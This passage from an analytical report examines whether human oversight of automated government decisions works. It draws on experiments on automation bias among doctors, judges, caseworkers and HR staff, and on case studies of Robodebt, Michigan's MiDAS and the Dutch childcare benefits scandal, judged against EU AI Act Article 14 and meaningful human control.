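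However, repayment does not always repair the harm. A tribunal can restore six months of benefit, but not the flat the claimant lost after two months without payment. Appeals also help only the people who bring them, and the conditions that Manheim and Homewood set are demanding. They note that feedback can hide errors, as in predictive policing. Something similar could happen if a fraud unit investigated only the claimants its software flagged and then trained the software on the results, because the unit would never learn about the people it had missed. Still, the objection holds for decisions that an agency can reverse quickly and fully. It is a reason to require more control where serious harm can occur before an appeal, and less elsewhere.

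The number of decisions is a more practical difficulty. At half an hour each, reviewing 10,000 suspensions a month would occupy about 33 caseworkers. An agency that decides millions of routine claims would need far more money to consider each one individually than most legislatures are likely to provide.

Control does not always require a person to consider each case individually, as the child allowance shows. For decisions that vary more, *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* proposes that a person set rules, values and limits before an AI agent acts, specify when the agent must refer a matter to a human, and revise these instructions after inspecting the results. The paper treats this both as oversight and as a way to achieve tracking, so oversight and control overlap here. It holds the person who sets the instructions answerable for the result even if she is not at fault, because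 she could have taken precautions earlier. A benefits agency could similarly let software approve straightforward claims but require an official to decide any suspension that affects a household with children.

This reply gives up the demand for human control over each individual decision, which was the original point of the campaign against autonomous weapons. It also works only if the person setting the limits can foresee roughly what the software will do. If she cannot, as with the unexplained fraud score, the agency would have to pay to have each case considered individually or stop using the score to suspend benefits.

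The remaining objection is that the weapons debate produced no finished standard because it never settled what meaningful human control requires. The European Society of International Law's *Filling the Empty Box* finds that international consensus went no further than the principle that humans must keep responsibility. Wood replies that the GGE's later change of wording did not reject the underlying idea. That reply has been weaker since September 2026, when the GGE adopted a phrase that no longer clearly requires the control to be human. Another reply is that the AI Act does not define "effective" oversight either, yet legislators still made it a legal requirement. A parliament can also regulate its own agencies without consensus among rival military powers.

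*Meaning-less Human Control* examines 28 air defence systems and looks more closely at four that were involved in failures. It finds that military practice has made a reduced human role seem normal and "appropriate", while diplomats were still debating what control should mean. This is a more serious problem than the lack of a definition. The same could happen in a benefits office if the agency treated whatever its caseworkers had time to do as meaningful control. To prevent this, a legislature would have to decide, before the agency sets the caseworkers' workload, what they must know and do.

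## Evidence on whether officials correct automated advice

Article 14 of the AI Act gives an overseer the power to reverse a wrong output, and many versions of meaningful human control let a person make the final decision in serious cases. These powers are of little use if that person can't tell a wrong output from a right one. Researchers have studied this ability through experiments and field records. The experiments test how people respond to advice of known quality, but few participants have been officials deciding real cases. Field records cover real decisions, but usually nobody knows how many of the outputs were wrong.

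### Doctors, judges and caseworkers with language models

A reviewer has to accept advice that is better than her own view and reject advice that is worse. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (August 2026) measures both. It compares 736 answers that 46 physicians gave unaided with their answers to the same cases when they had a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model. Physicians adopted the right answer in 64% of cases where they had been wrong alone and the model was right, and kept the right answer in 65% of cases where they had been right alone and the model was wrong.

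When the model's advice came with a supporting citation, physicians adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% without one, but their resistance to wrong advice fell from 92% to 35%. The cases with citations may have differed from the others in other ways, so the citations may not explain the whole gap. Still, if an agency prints a regulation number under every recommendation in the hope that caseworkers will look it up, they may instead just trust the recommendation more.

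The largest recent trial in a public institution provides less evidence about errors. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomised 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan into three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an assistant built on Pakistani case law and statutes, and training in how to use it. The second received the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course. Districts with more judges in the first group resolved more cases, about 6.3% more at the median level of exposure, and appeals fell slightly.

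Appeals are a weak measure of whether judges caught the assistant's mistakes, because a losing party may not recognise a mistake or be able to afford an appeal. The effect of the training is more informative. Judges who received it used the assistant about four times as much as those who took the general course, but they shifted towards improving and summarising text and away from open-ended legal questions, where a false answer is more likely and takes longer to check. The training seems to have reduced the number of errors judges needed to catch, whether or not it made them better at catching errors.

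Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested directly whether caseworkers correct a chatbot's errors. Each of 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles answered 45 multiple-choice questions without looking anything up. The caseworkers help people apply for food stamps and do not decide claims, but the questions reflected errors that government eligibility workers make. A control group of 31 got 49% right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers had fixed in advance how many suggestions would be wrong, from none to 21.

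Wrong suggestions made caseworkers much less accurate. On the 35 questions where some participants saw a wrong suggestion, the control group scored 38%, caseworkers with a correct suggestion 73%, and caseworkers with a wrong suggestion less than 19%. Accuracy fell most on easy questions, from 75% in the control group to 30% with a wrong suggestion. Those figures are rough because only four of the 35 questions were easy, but most caseworkers would have answered these four correctly without the chatbot.

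The same caseworkers also rejected good advice. Chatbots that were right at least 96% of the time raised average accuracy to only 76%. Even with a chatbot that never made a mistake, caseworkers got only 65% of the hard questions right. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". The plateau begins when the chatbot is right about 80% of the time. The real chatbot behind the experiment was close to that level, scoring 85% on the study's questions.

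Caseworkers seem to have trusted the chatbot both too much and too little because they could not tell its good suggestions from its bad ones. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation (0.04) with its actual accuracy, and experience helped only a little. They did not slow down to check the suggestions either, taking a median of 37 seconds per question with a suggestion and 38 without. More than a third failed a test of whether they were reading the instructions closely. The researchers kept them in the main results because caseworkers are often distracted at work too, which seems fair.

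Gosciak and colleagues suggest adding quotations from the rules so that caseworkers can check the answer. Given how citations affected the physicians, this would need its own trial. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a 14-week pilot of the chatbot in Los Angeles alongside the experiment, and reports that caseworkers tended to use it less over time. It puts the gain in accuracy at 40%. This is probably the same improvement as the 21 percentage points that Gosciak and colleagues report, since 21 points on a base of 49% is a relative gain of about 43%.

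### Colorado's adjudicators

A trial in Colorado, in which officials did part of their normal job, had a more encouraging result. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, worked with eight adjudicators who decide unemployment benefit claims. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, the adjudicator sends them follow-up questions. The eight adjudicators drafted these questions for 200 past claims, using a language model in some weeks but not in others.

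The adjudicators used the model's draft unchanged only 22% of the time, discarded it about 1% of the time, and edited it in the remaining cases. Reviewers from the agency's quality team, who did not know where each draft came from, clearly preferred the edited versions to the model's raw drafts. Magesh and colleagues found no sign of automation bias.

The model did not improve the adjudicators' work on average. The reviewers liked drafts written with it about as much as those written without it, and the four seconds it saved per draft were not statistically significant. All eight adjudicators still called it useful, so an agency that had only surveyed its staff would have concluded that the tool worked.

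These were favourable conditions. The agency chose the participants, nobody had a backlog to clear, and the questions participants wrote unaided during the trial were much better than those the agency had originally sent out in the same cases. Editing a draft also differs from rejecting a fraud score, because suggested questions are meant to be edited and a poor one usually delays a claimant's case rather than depriving her of income. The trial measured the quality of the drafts and did not count how many errors the adjudicators caught or missed.

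### Fair advice, biased advice and selective adherence

Some errors are harder to see because each output looks reasonable by itself. In a University of Washington experiment, described in HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose three of five job candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and names and affiliations indicated their race. Participants chose once without advice and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased suggestions. Their choices mirrored the bias in the suggestions. One of the remedies the team tried reduced the bias in their choices by 13%.

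The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) ran a similar experiment with professionals. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). Each participant chose between two applicants for a job or a loan twelve times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much borrowed money to return, and participants earned more if the person they chose had done well.

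One group decided without AI. Another saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned the third group that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate.

Participants who decided alone tended to prefer women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI, which also left Italian applicants at a disadvantage. The warning did not help much, because participants followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. In the JRC's summary of the research, EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

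Participants were averse to the AI advice, but it still moved their choices on average in the direction of its bias. Gaudeul and colleagues do not call this automation bias, and it would be wrong to do so. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, participants picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by following either AI throughout. A reviewer who disagrees with the software nearly half the time looks independent but may not protect people any better against discrimination.

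The participants' own preferences also mattered, which fits earlier research on *selective adherence*, the tendency to follow advice when it matches a stereotype and discount it otherwise. Three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, tested for this by asking participants to judge teachers' performance using a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. In the first, the 605 participants followed an algorithm no more readily than a human expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. In the second, the 904 participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

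The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither effect. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers thought had made officials more alert to discrimination. If they are right, people can lose the habit of selective adherence, although nobody knows how long a scandal's effect lasts.

In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. Officers might therefore correct a faulty system when their intuition is sound, but they would also overrule a fair one when their intuition is prejudiced, which limits what an agency can achieve by buying better software.

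Knowledge of AI also affects how people use it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries, none of them officials, an identification task in a national security setting. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with limited skill overestimate themselves. A short introductory course could therefore make some officials worse reviewers by replacing their suspicion of AI with overconfidence.

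The 2023 experiments found less blind trust than the 2026 ones. One reason may be that language models are more persuasive than a bare score, but what participants knew probably matters more. The Dutch participants had contrary evidence in front of them, and the police officers had an intuition to compare with the advice. The Los Angeles caseworkers often had neither, as their 49% score without help suggests.

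### Override rates in live systems

Outside the laboratory, the most common evidence is the override rate, the share of outputs that officials change. Published rates are usually very low.

Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that Spanish police officers kept VioGén's assessment of the risk of domestic violence in 95% of cases. In Catalonia, prison staff use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate how likely inmates are to reoffend, and the estimate informs decisions about leave and parole. According to a 2021 investigation by the newspaper *La Vanguardia*, staff departed from the tool's result in 3.2% of cases. In Poland, employment office clerks could change the category the software had assigned to a jobseeker, but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. The researcher Jędrzej Niklas and the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group that investigated the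 system, attributed this to a lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the process was objective.

These figures are several years old, and Poland abandoned its system in 2019. Critics often cite such figures as proof that human review is a formality. The rates themselves do not support that reading, but the Polish clerks' reasons do, because none of them concerns whether the jobseeker was in the right category.

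The override rate, the share of automated recommendations that officials change, doesn't show whether their review reduces errors. Review reduces errors only if officials correct more than they introduce, and the override rate includes both kinds of change. Suppose software makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and caseworkers change 30 of them, an override rate of 3%. If those 30 were the only wrong ones, the caseworkers corrected every error. If 200 were wrong, they missed at least 170. If 30 were wrong but the caseworkers changed 30 others, they doubled the number of errors to 60. A high rate is just as ambiguous, since caseworkers who change 300 recommendations when only 30 are wrong introduce at least 270 new errors.

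In the Los Angeles experiment, caseworkers reported following about 70% of the chatbot's suggestions, and Gosciak and colleagues found no significant difference in agreement between more and less accurate chatbots. An agency that knew only the override rate could not have told whether its chatbot was right half the time or always.

The override rate also depends on what the rules and the interface allow. VioGén let officers raise the risk level but not lower it, so the 5% of changes includes no corrections of exaggerated risk, even when officers noticed it. In Poland, clerks entered jobseekers' answers themselves, so a clerk who disliked the likely result could record a different answer before the software ran, and this would not appear as an override.

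To interpret an override rate, an agency needs to know how many outputs were wrong, and often it can't find out. An inmate who stays in prison because of a high risk score can't show that he would not have reoffended. If police protect a woman because VioGén rated her at high risk and nothing happens to her, they can't tell whether the rating was wrong or the protection worked.

In other cases people disagree about what the right answer is. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses a hiring tool whose provider has built in a statistical measure of fairness. Article 14 requires oversight to protect fundamental rights, so the overseer should apply EU non-discrimination law rather than the provider's measure. But courts have tended to decide what counts as discrimination from the context, relying less on statistics. If nobody can state the correct outcome in advance, it is very hard to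 show that automation bias led the overseer away from it.

### The screeners in Allegheny County

Since 2016, staff who answer the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have seen a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the risk to a child. They decide whether to "screen in" the call, meaning that someone will investigate the family. A technical fault caused the software to display some wrong scores, and researchers could later calculate the correct ones, which is rare in field data.

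De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this accident to study how the screeners used the tool. Introducing the tool had changed the screeners' decisions, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score misestimated the risk, even when overriding the recommendation required a supervisor's approval.

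Comparing how screeners responded to right and wrong scores from the same system gives better evidence than an override rate. However, the "right" score is only the one the model would have produced without the fault, and it could still be mistaken about a family. The screeners resisted wrong scores more often than right ones, but this does not show that they caught every wrong score.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined four years of decisions in the same county. Following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the screen-in rates for Black and white children. The screeners' own decisions reduced the gap to 9%, whereas the JRC's professionals had reproduced a disparity. In interviews, the screeners said they considered the family's whole situation and compensated for things they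 knew the tool handled badly. The effect on accuracy was less clear, so the research does not establish that every departure from the score was a good one.

### Green's case against oversight policies

In a review of 41 policies on government algorithms, last revised in October 2022, Green argues that policymakers have assumed people can oversee algorithms effectively, although most of the evidence suggests they cannot. People follow wrong advice, reject good advice, and often cannot tell which is which. Explanations, a popular remedy, do not reliably help them.

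Green also argues that when governments rely on this assumption anyway, their oversight policies legitimise flawed systems and create a false sense of security. Requiring human oversight gives the public a reason to accept a system that would otherwise look too error-prone or controversial to use. The system's faults remain, and the vendor and the agency can blame the official who failed to catch them. He wants institutions to justify a system before they adopt it.

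Research since 2022 both supports and weakens the first half of Green's argument. The Los Angeles caseworkers closely fit his description, and the JRC's participants discriminated under the influence of an AI they had been warned about. The Allegheny screeners, the Colorado adjudicators and the officials who rejected most of the software's matches in EU airline passenger data are evidence against it. The physicians made more correct decisions with a language model even though they accepted some bad advice. The claim that people cannot oversee software is too strong, but they often fail, and an agency has no good reason to assume that its own staff will be exceptions.

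That is enough to support the second half of Green's argument, which requires only that lawmakers treat human review as a safeguard without checking whether it works, not that review always fails. The European Commission comes close to doing this in its draft exemption for software that summarises medical reports, where it takes the case handler's review for granted.

Nobody can observe which systems governments would have rejected without the promise of a human reviewer, so it is hard to measure how often that promise leads them to adopt one. Some governments would presumably have gone ahead anyway, without a reviewer. For people wrongly flagged by those systems, even a mediocre reviewer could be an improvement, provided the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce.

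### Conditions under which people corrected errors

No experiment has varied all the relevant conditions one at a time, so this paragraph compares studies that differ in many ways. The clearest difference is access to information that did not come from the software. The Allegheny screeners had spoken to the caller and could look at the family's records. The Colorado adjudicators had the accounts of both the worker and the employer. In Los Angeles, the caseworkers had a short description of a client, the question and whatever they remembered of the rules. A benefits agency that shows its staff a fraud score without the file puts them in a similar position.

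Information helps people only if they know how to use it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* found that trained physicians resisted about two thirds of the wrong advice in cases they could answer correctly alone. Years of general experience are a poor predictor of whether someone will resist wrong advice, as the Los Angeles results show. The screeners in Allegheny, by contrast, knew specific things that their tool got wrong.

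Staff also need to be able to disagree without much trouble. In Colorado, they could delete one question, rewrite another and keep the rest. The Polish clerks feared their supervisors, but the Allegheny screeners departed from wrong scores even when they had to ask a supervisor first. Requiring approval therefore does not rule out correction, and a supervisor's attitude may matter more than the rule.

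Time mattered in the Colorado trial, though its effect is hard to separate from the trial's other advantages. Magesh and colleagues expect the tool to be most valuable during a backlog, when an agency hires many inexperienced adjudicators. Their findings partly support this, because the two adjudicators who said the tool often suggested new topics wrote clearly better questions with it. But inexperienced staff working through a backlog would also have the least time and knowledge to correct the model, and the trial did not test those conditions.

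*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and American air defences, and recommends training, design and organisational processes to reduce automation bias. The Pakistani trial supports training that teaches people which tasks to give to a particular tool. Professionals in the JRC study asked for guidance on when to override the system and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out to be right. Without feedback, caseworkers cannot find out when they were wrong to trust a score.

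All of these conditions help with errors that are visible in a single case. For example, a screener can notice that a score doesn't fit the family she has just heard about. The bias in the JRC's study was harder to notice because choosing a man over a similarly qualified woman is not obviously wrong in any one pair of applicants. It appeared only when the researchers combined thousands of choices, far more than any individual reviewer saw.

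## Three failed benefit systems judged by both concepts

Experiments on automated advice almost always have a person review each case, but benefits agencies have sometimes removed that person. Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's fraud-detection system, MiDAS, sent people demands for money that no official had checked. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials examined every file the software selected, but parents still suffered serious harm.

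The AI Act did not exist when these agencies built their systems, but we can still ask whether an overseer with the abilities listed in Article 14, such as understanding a system's limits and overriding its output, would have found the fault. For meaningful human control, we ask instead whether the system responded to the right reasons (tracking) and whether someone understood both the system and their own responsibility for it (tracing).

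### Robodebt

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and the law sets each payment by what they actually earned in that fortnight. Employers report earnings to the tax office for longer periods, often a whole year. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview by the royal commission that investigated Robodebt, which explains how the scheme used the two sets of figures:

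1. Software compared the employer's figure with what the person had reported to the Department of Human Services (DHS).
2. If the figures differed, DHS sent a letter telling the person to explain the difference online.
3. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or simply confirmed the employer's total, the software spread that total evenly over the fortnights in the period.
4. Where the averaged income was too high for the benefit paid, the software raised a debt, in some cases with a 10% penalty.
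5. DHS recovered the money from current benefits, through debt collectors or by taking tax refunds.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. If her employer reported her earnings as covering the whole year, the software would assign A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights. She would appear to have hidden A$13,000 of income while on benefits.

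Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest differences. They contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for exact dates and payments. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017) describes this as human intervention in every investigation. Under Robodebt, DHS deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters and told officers to direct people to the website. By late 2016 the software was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings*.

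People were still in command of the scheme. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for the policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 the social services minister, Scott Morrison, agreed that officials should develop the proposal and work on the necessary legislative change. But the version that went to Cabinet in March did not mention averaging, the scheme's central method, and stated that no legislation was needed. Cabinet approved the scheme on that basis.

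In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact, so DHS could have expected the software to average the income of most of the others. Many of them had moved since they claimed. DHS's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, but the scheme went back about five years. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* reports that 526,000 people received debt notices. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* links the scheme to suicides.

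DHS paused the scheme in January 2017 after public criticism. The Ombudsman investigated and concluded in April that the scheme complied with the law, and DHS resumed it. It continued until late 2019, when the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. The government settled with victims for A$1.2 billion in 2020.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people referred by the royal commission. It found that Mark Withnell, a DHS manager, had intentionally misled DSS officers while they prepared the Cabinet proposal, and that Serena Wilson of DSS had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It classed both acts as serious corrupt conduct, but did not refer either person to prosecutors because key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial. It found that the other four, including Morrison, had not engaged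 in corrupt conduct. The Australian Government, by then led by the opposing party, said former ministers bore "ultimate responsibility".

The royal commission described Robodebt as "a system of business rules", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, so the system would probably fall outside the AI Act. If Article 14 had applied anyway, an overseer with access to the files could have found wrong debts quickly, and one call to the woman's employer would have cleared her.

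But DSS lawyers had identified the legal problem before the scheme began, so finding the fault was not the main difficulty. DHS also had the power to halt the software and used it in January 2017. Article 14 would have given an overseer abilities that the people in charge already had. Overseers under Article 14 are also meant to look for anomalies, but this software was mostly doing what its designers intended.

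If the relevant reasons were those in the social security law, Robodebt failed the tracking condition, because the software did not take account of when a person had earned the money. It did respond well to the government's wish for savings. The tracing condition was probably satisfied. The royal commission found that Withnell knew the scheme would use averaging and knew of the advice that this was unlawful, and someone in that position could foresee that people would hold him responsible. So if the reasons that count are those of the people in charge, Robodebt was under meaningful human control, like the commander's unlawful attack in the philosophers' example.

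### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which cost US$47 million, in October 2013. Claimants who later sued described how it worked, and a federal appeals court set out their account in its 2019 opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*:

1. MiDAS compared employers' wage reports with what claimants had reported. Where it had only a total for the quarter, it spread the total evenly over the weeks.
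2. If the figures differed, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account that the claimant no longer used, and allowed ten days for a reply.
3. If the claimant did not reply, or ticked certain answers, MiDAS issued a finding of fraud.
4. The agency demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take it from wages and tax refunds.

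The averaging produced the same error as in Australia. Someone who earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter and then claimed benefits for the other seven would appear to have earned about $460 every week, including the seven when she had no work.

In many cases, no official was involved between the wage report and the fraud finding. In others, the software identified the case and staff had some involvement. The agency stopped issuing automatic findings in August 2015. After that, only trained staff could decide that someone had committed fraud.

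Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud in less than two years, and that a state review of some of these cases found errors in 93% of those it checked. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that at least 20,000 people were falsely accused. It also describes a data-import fault that often caused the system to accuse people based on incomplete information.

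The agency then reviewed cases in which staff had played some part. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that it overturned 6,872 of the first 14,454, or 47.5%. Averaged quarterly wages were a factor in 72% of these reversals. Staff involvement may have considerably reduced the number of false findings, though many remained and the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

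Before these reviews, state auditors had found that the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people of fraud, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). People can hardly defend themselves if they do not know what they are accused of, and those who never saw the notice missed the deadline for an appeal.

By August 2017 the agency had new leaders and was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that claimants could seek damages from the state for taking their property without a fair procedure. The state settled the case for $20 million later that year, seven years after the automatic findings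 had stopped.

The steps the claimants described are fixed rules, so MiDAS would probably fall outside the AI Act unless another part of it had learned its criteria from data. If the Act did apply, the abilities that Article 14 is meant to give overseers would have been most likely to expose this failure of the three. With 93% of automatic findings wrong, an overseer who checked ten of them properly could expect to find about nine errors. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that fraud findings survived in only 8% of appeals. People who appeal are not a random sample, but such a low figure should also have led someone to investigate.

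However, the overseer would have needed more than the MiDAS screen. If the system had failed to import a wage record, it would have been missing from her screen too. She would have had to call the claimant or the employer, which Article 14 does not require.

MiDAS also failed the tracking condition. A finding of fraud means that someone intended to deceive, and neither a difference between two figures nor an unanswered questionnaire shows that. A liar and a person who had stopped checking an old account could receive the same finding. Tracing is harder to judge. Someone must have decided to count silence as fraud and could have foreseen the effect. But if nobody knew about the import fault, nobody understood what the system would do. The condition can also be met by a person who was "in a position to understand", and the agency could have compared the findings with employers' records at any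 time, so MiDAS would pass on a lenient reading.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office's benefits department pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 to 2019 it used a risk model, which the Dutch data protection authority describes in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*:

1. A parent applied or reported a change, and software calculated the allowance and prepared a draft decision.
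2. Once a month, the model gave each application a score between 0 and 1. It used a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and nursery, and had learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications.
3. The department took out the applications with the highest scores, in principle all those above 0.8, for officials to examine. Most of the others became formal decisions automatically.
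4. An official checked each selected file, often asked the parent for evidence, and decided whether to pay.

Officials made every decision on the selected files, but could not see why the model had selected them. New applicants received no money until the check was finished.

Until late 2019 the department and the courts applied the law so strictly that a parent who could not prove she had paid her full share of the costs could lose the whole allowance. A parent who had received €10,000 and was €500 short in her own payments might have to repay all €10,000. According to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, had upheld decisions against them. The head of the data protection authority called these rulings "of an unprecedented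 seriousness", according to Dutch News' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021).

In *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the benefits department studied what happened to people after the model selected them. The model had selected about 26,000 applications for childcare allowance and 67,000 for rent allowance, and officials reduced or stopped the allowance in 60 to 70% of these cases. The department found no sign that officials treated these people more harshly than people selected in other ways, but it did not assess whether any decision was right. Its own staff collected the data, and two professors checked the design and results.

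Being no harsher than other checks is also a weak defence when every kind of check was harsh. The study included 100 childcare files that the model had selected and in which officials had stopped the allowance. Officials wrote to the parent in 92 of these cases, and in 88 they received no reply or an incomplete one. The law required them to send a reminder before stopping the payment, but they did so in only 6 of the 88.

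The model probably played a smaller part in the scandal than its reputation suggests. Of the more than 80,000 people it selected for either allowance, about 5,500 are recognised victims. The department wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents, so it probably found most of them in other ways, such as by investigating whole childcare organisations, and a fairer model would not have protected those parents.

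The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. That November, the data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million for unlawful use of nationality data (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021)). It imposed another €3.7 million fine over a fraud blacklist of 270,000 people, including some of the parents (Dutch News' *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022)). One part of the state paid these fines to another, while a separate body compensates the parents. In 2024, the authority still thought that "very little has changed" in the government's use of algorithms (Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024)).

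Because the model learned from examples, it would count as AI, and its use in deciding benefits would make it high-risk. Oversight under Article 14 could have exposed one serious fault. The model rated applicants without Dutch nationality as a higher risk, which the data protection authority found discriminatory. An official who could see the indicators might have objected, and a supervisor who compared the selected applicants with all applicants would have had better evidence. The department removed the indicator in October 2018, but only because it no longer helped to predict errors.

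Article 14 could have done little about the harm that followed selection. Officials already had the power to disregard a high score, and they left the allowance unchanged or raised it in 30 to 40% of cases. They ruined families by reclaiming so much money and by doing so little before they stopped a payment. An overseer who understood the model perfectly might still not have questioned either practice.

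The whole arrangement, including staff and rules, also failed the tracking condition, because it hardly distinguished a parent who owed €500 from one who had invented a child's nursery place. This is true even if officials were following the law as the courts then interpreted it, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask about moral reasons, and the size of a parent's mistake is plainly one of them. It is also doubtful that the arrangement met the tracing condition, because the model's builders did not decide cases, the officials did not know how the model selected cases, and both could regard the severity of the outcome as a matter for the legislature or the courts.

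### What a caseworker could have changed

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* summarises the royal commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". This is partly right, since Australia's compliance officers used to make the enquiries that would have prevented many of the false debts. But Services Australia, the agency that succeeded DHS, lists a "PAYG Manual Intervention Process" among the earlier versions of Robodebt. Staff handled those cases in 2015, and DHS still relied on the tax office's figures to raise a debt when someone did not reply, which was unlawful even with staff involved.

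All three agencies treated an unanswered letter as if it were evidence. In Australia it led to income averaging, in Michigan to a finding of fraud, and in the Netherlands often to the end of the allowance. The Dutch official who stopped a payment after one letter did by hand what software did in the other two countries. A caseworker protects the claimant only if her job includes finding out why nobody answered and she has the time and legal power to do so.

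The tracking condition identifies this fault better than Article 14 does, because a decision based on a claimant's silence does not respond to whether the claimant was entitled to the money. An overseer can have every ability listed in Article 14 and still work in an office that counts silence against the claimant. But no inspector or court enforces the tracking condition, so it would not have made any of the three agencies stop.

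Robodebt poses a further problem because some of the people in charge knew about the fault. A caseworker with the power to override a debt still cannot override a Cabinet decision. The Ombudsman, who was independent of DHS, also failed to stop the scheme after an official had misled his office. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended changes above the caseworker's level. Proposals to Cabinet should state whether they need new legislation and include any legal advice on the question, officials should have a statutory duty to assist the Ombudsman, and the government should consider creating a body to audit automated decisions.

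The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has since implemented the recommendations on the budget process and on agencies' responses to the Ombudsman. But Terry Carney, a legal scholar, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that reforms since the scandal protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes. Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission, had a similar doubt about her own recommendations. She wrote that whether the public service could prevent another Robodebt would depend on the will of the government of the day.

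## Turning human oversight into a testable requirement

Article 14 of the AI Act requires "effective" human oversight but gives no measure of effectiveness, and the European standard that might supply one is still a draft. This makes it hard for inspectors to judge whether oversight works, even when they can confirm that it takes place. In the Dutch benefits department, for example, officials did examine the files its model selected, but confirming this would not have shown an inspector whether their work protected anyone.

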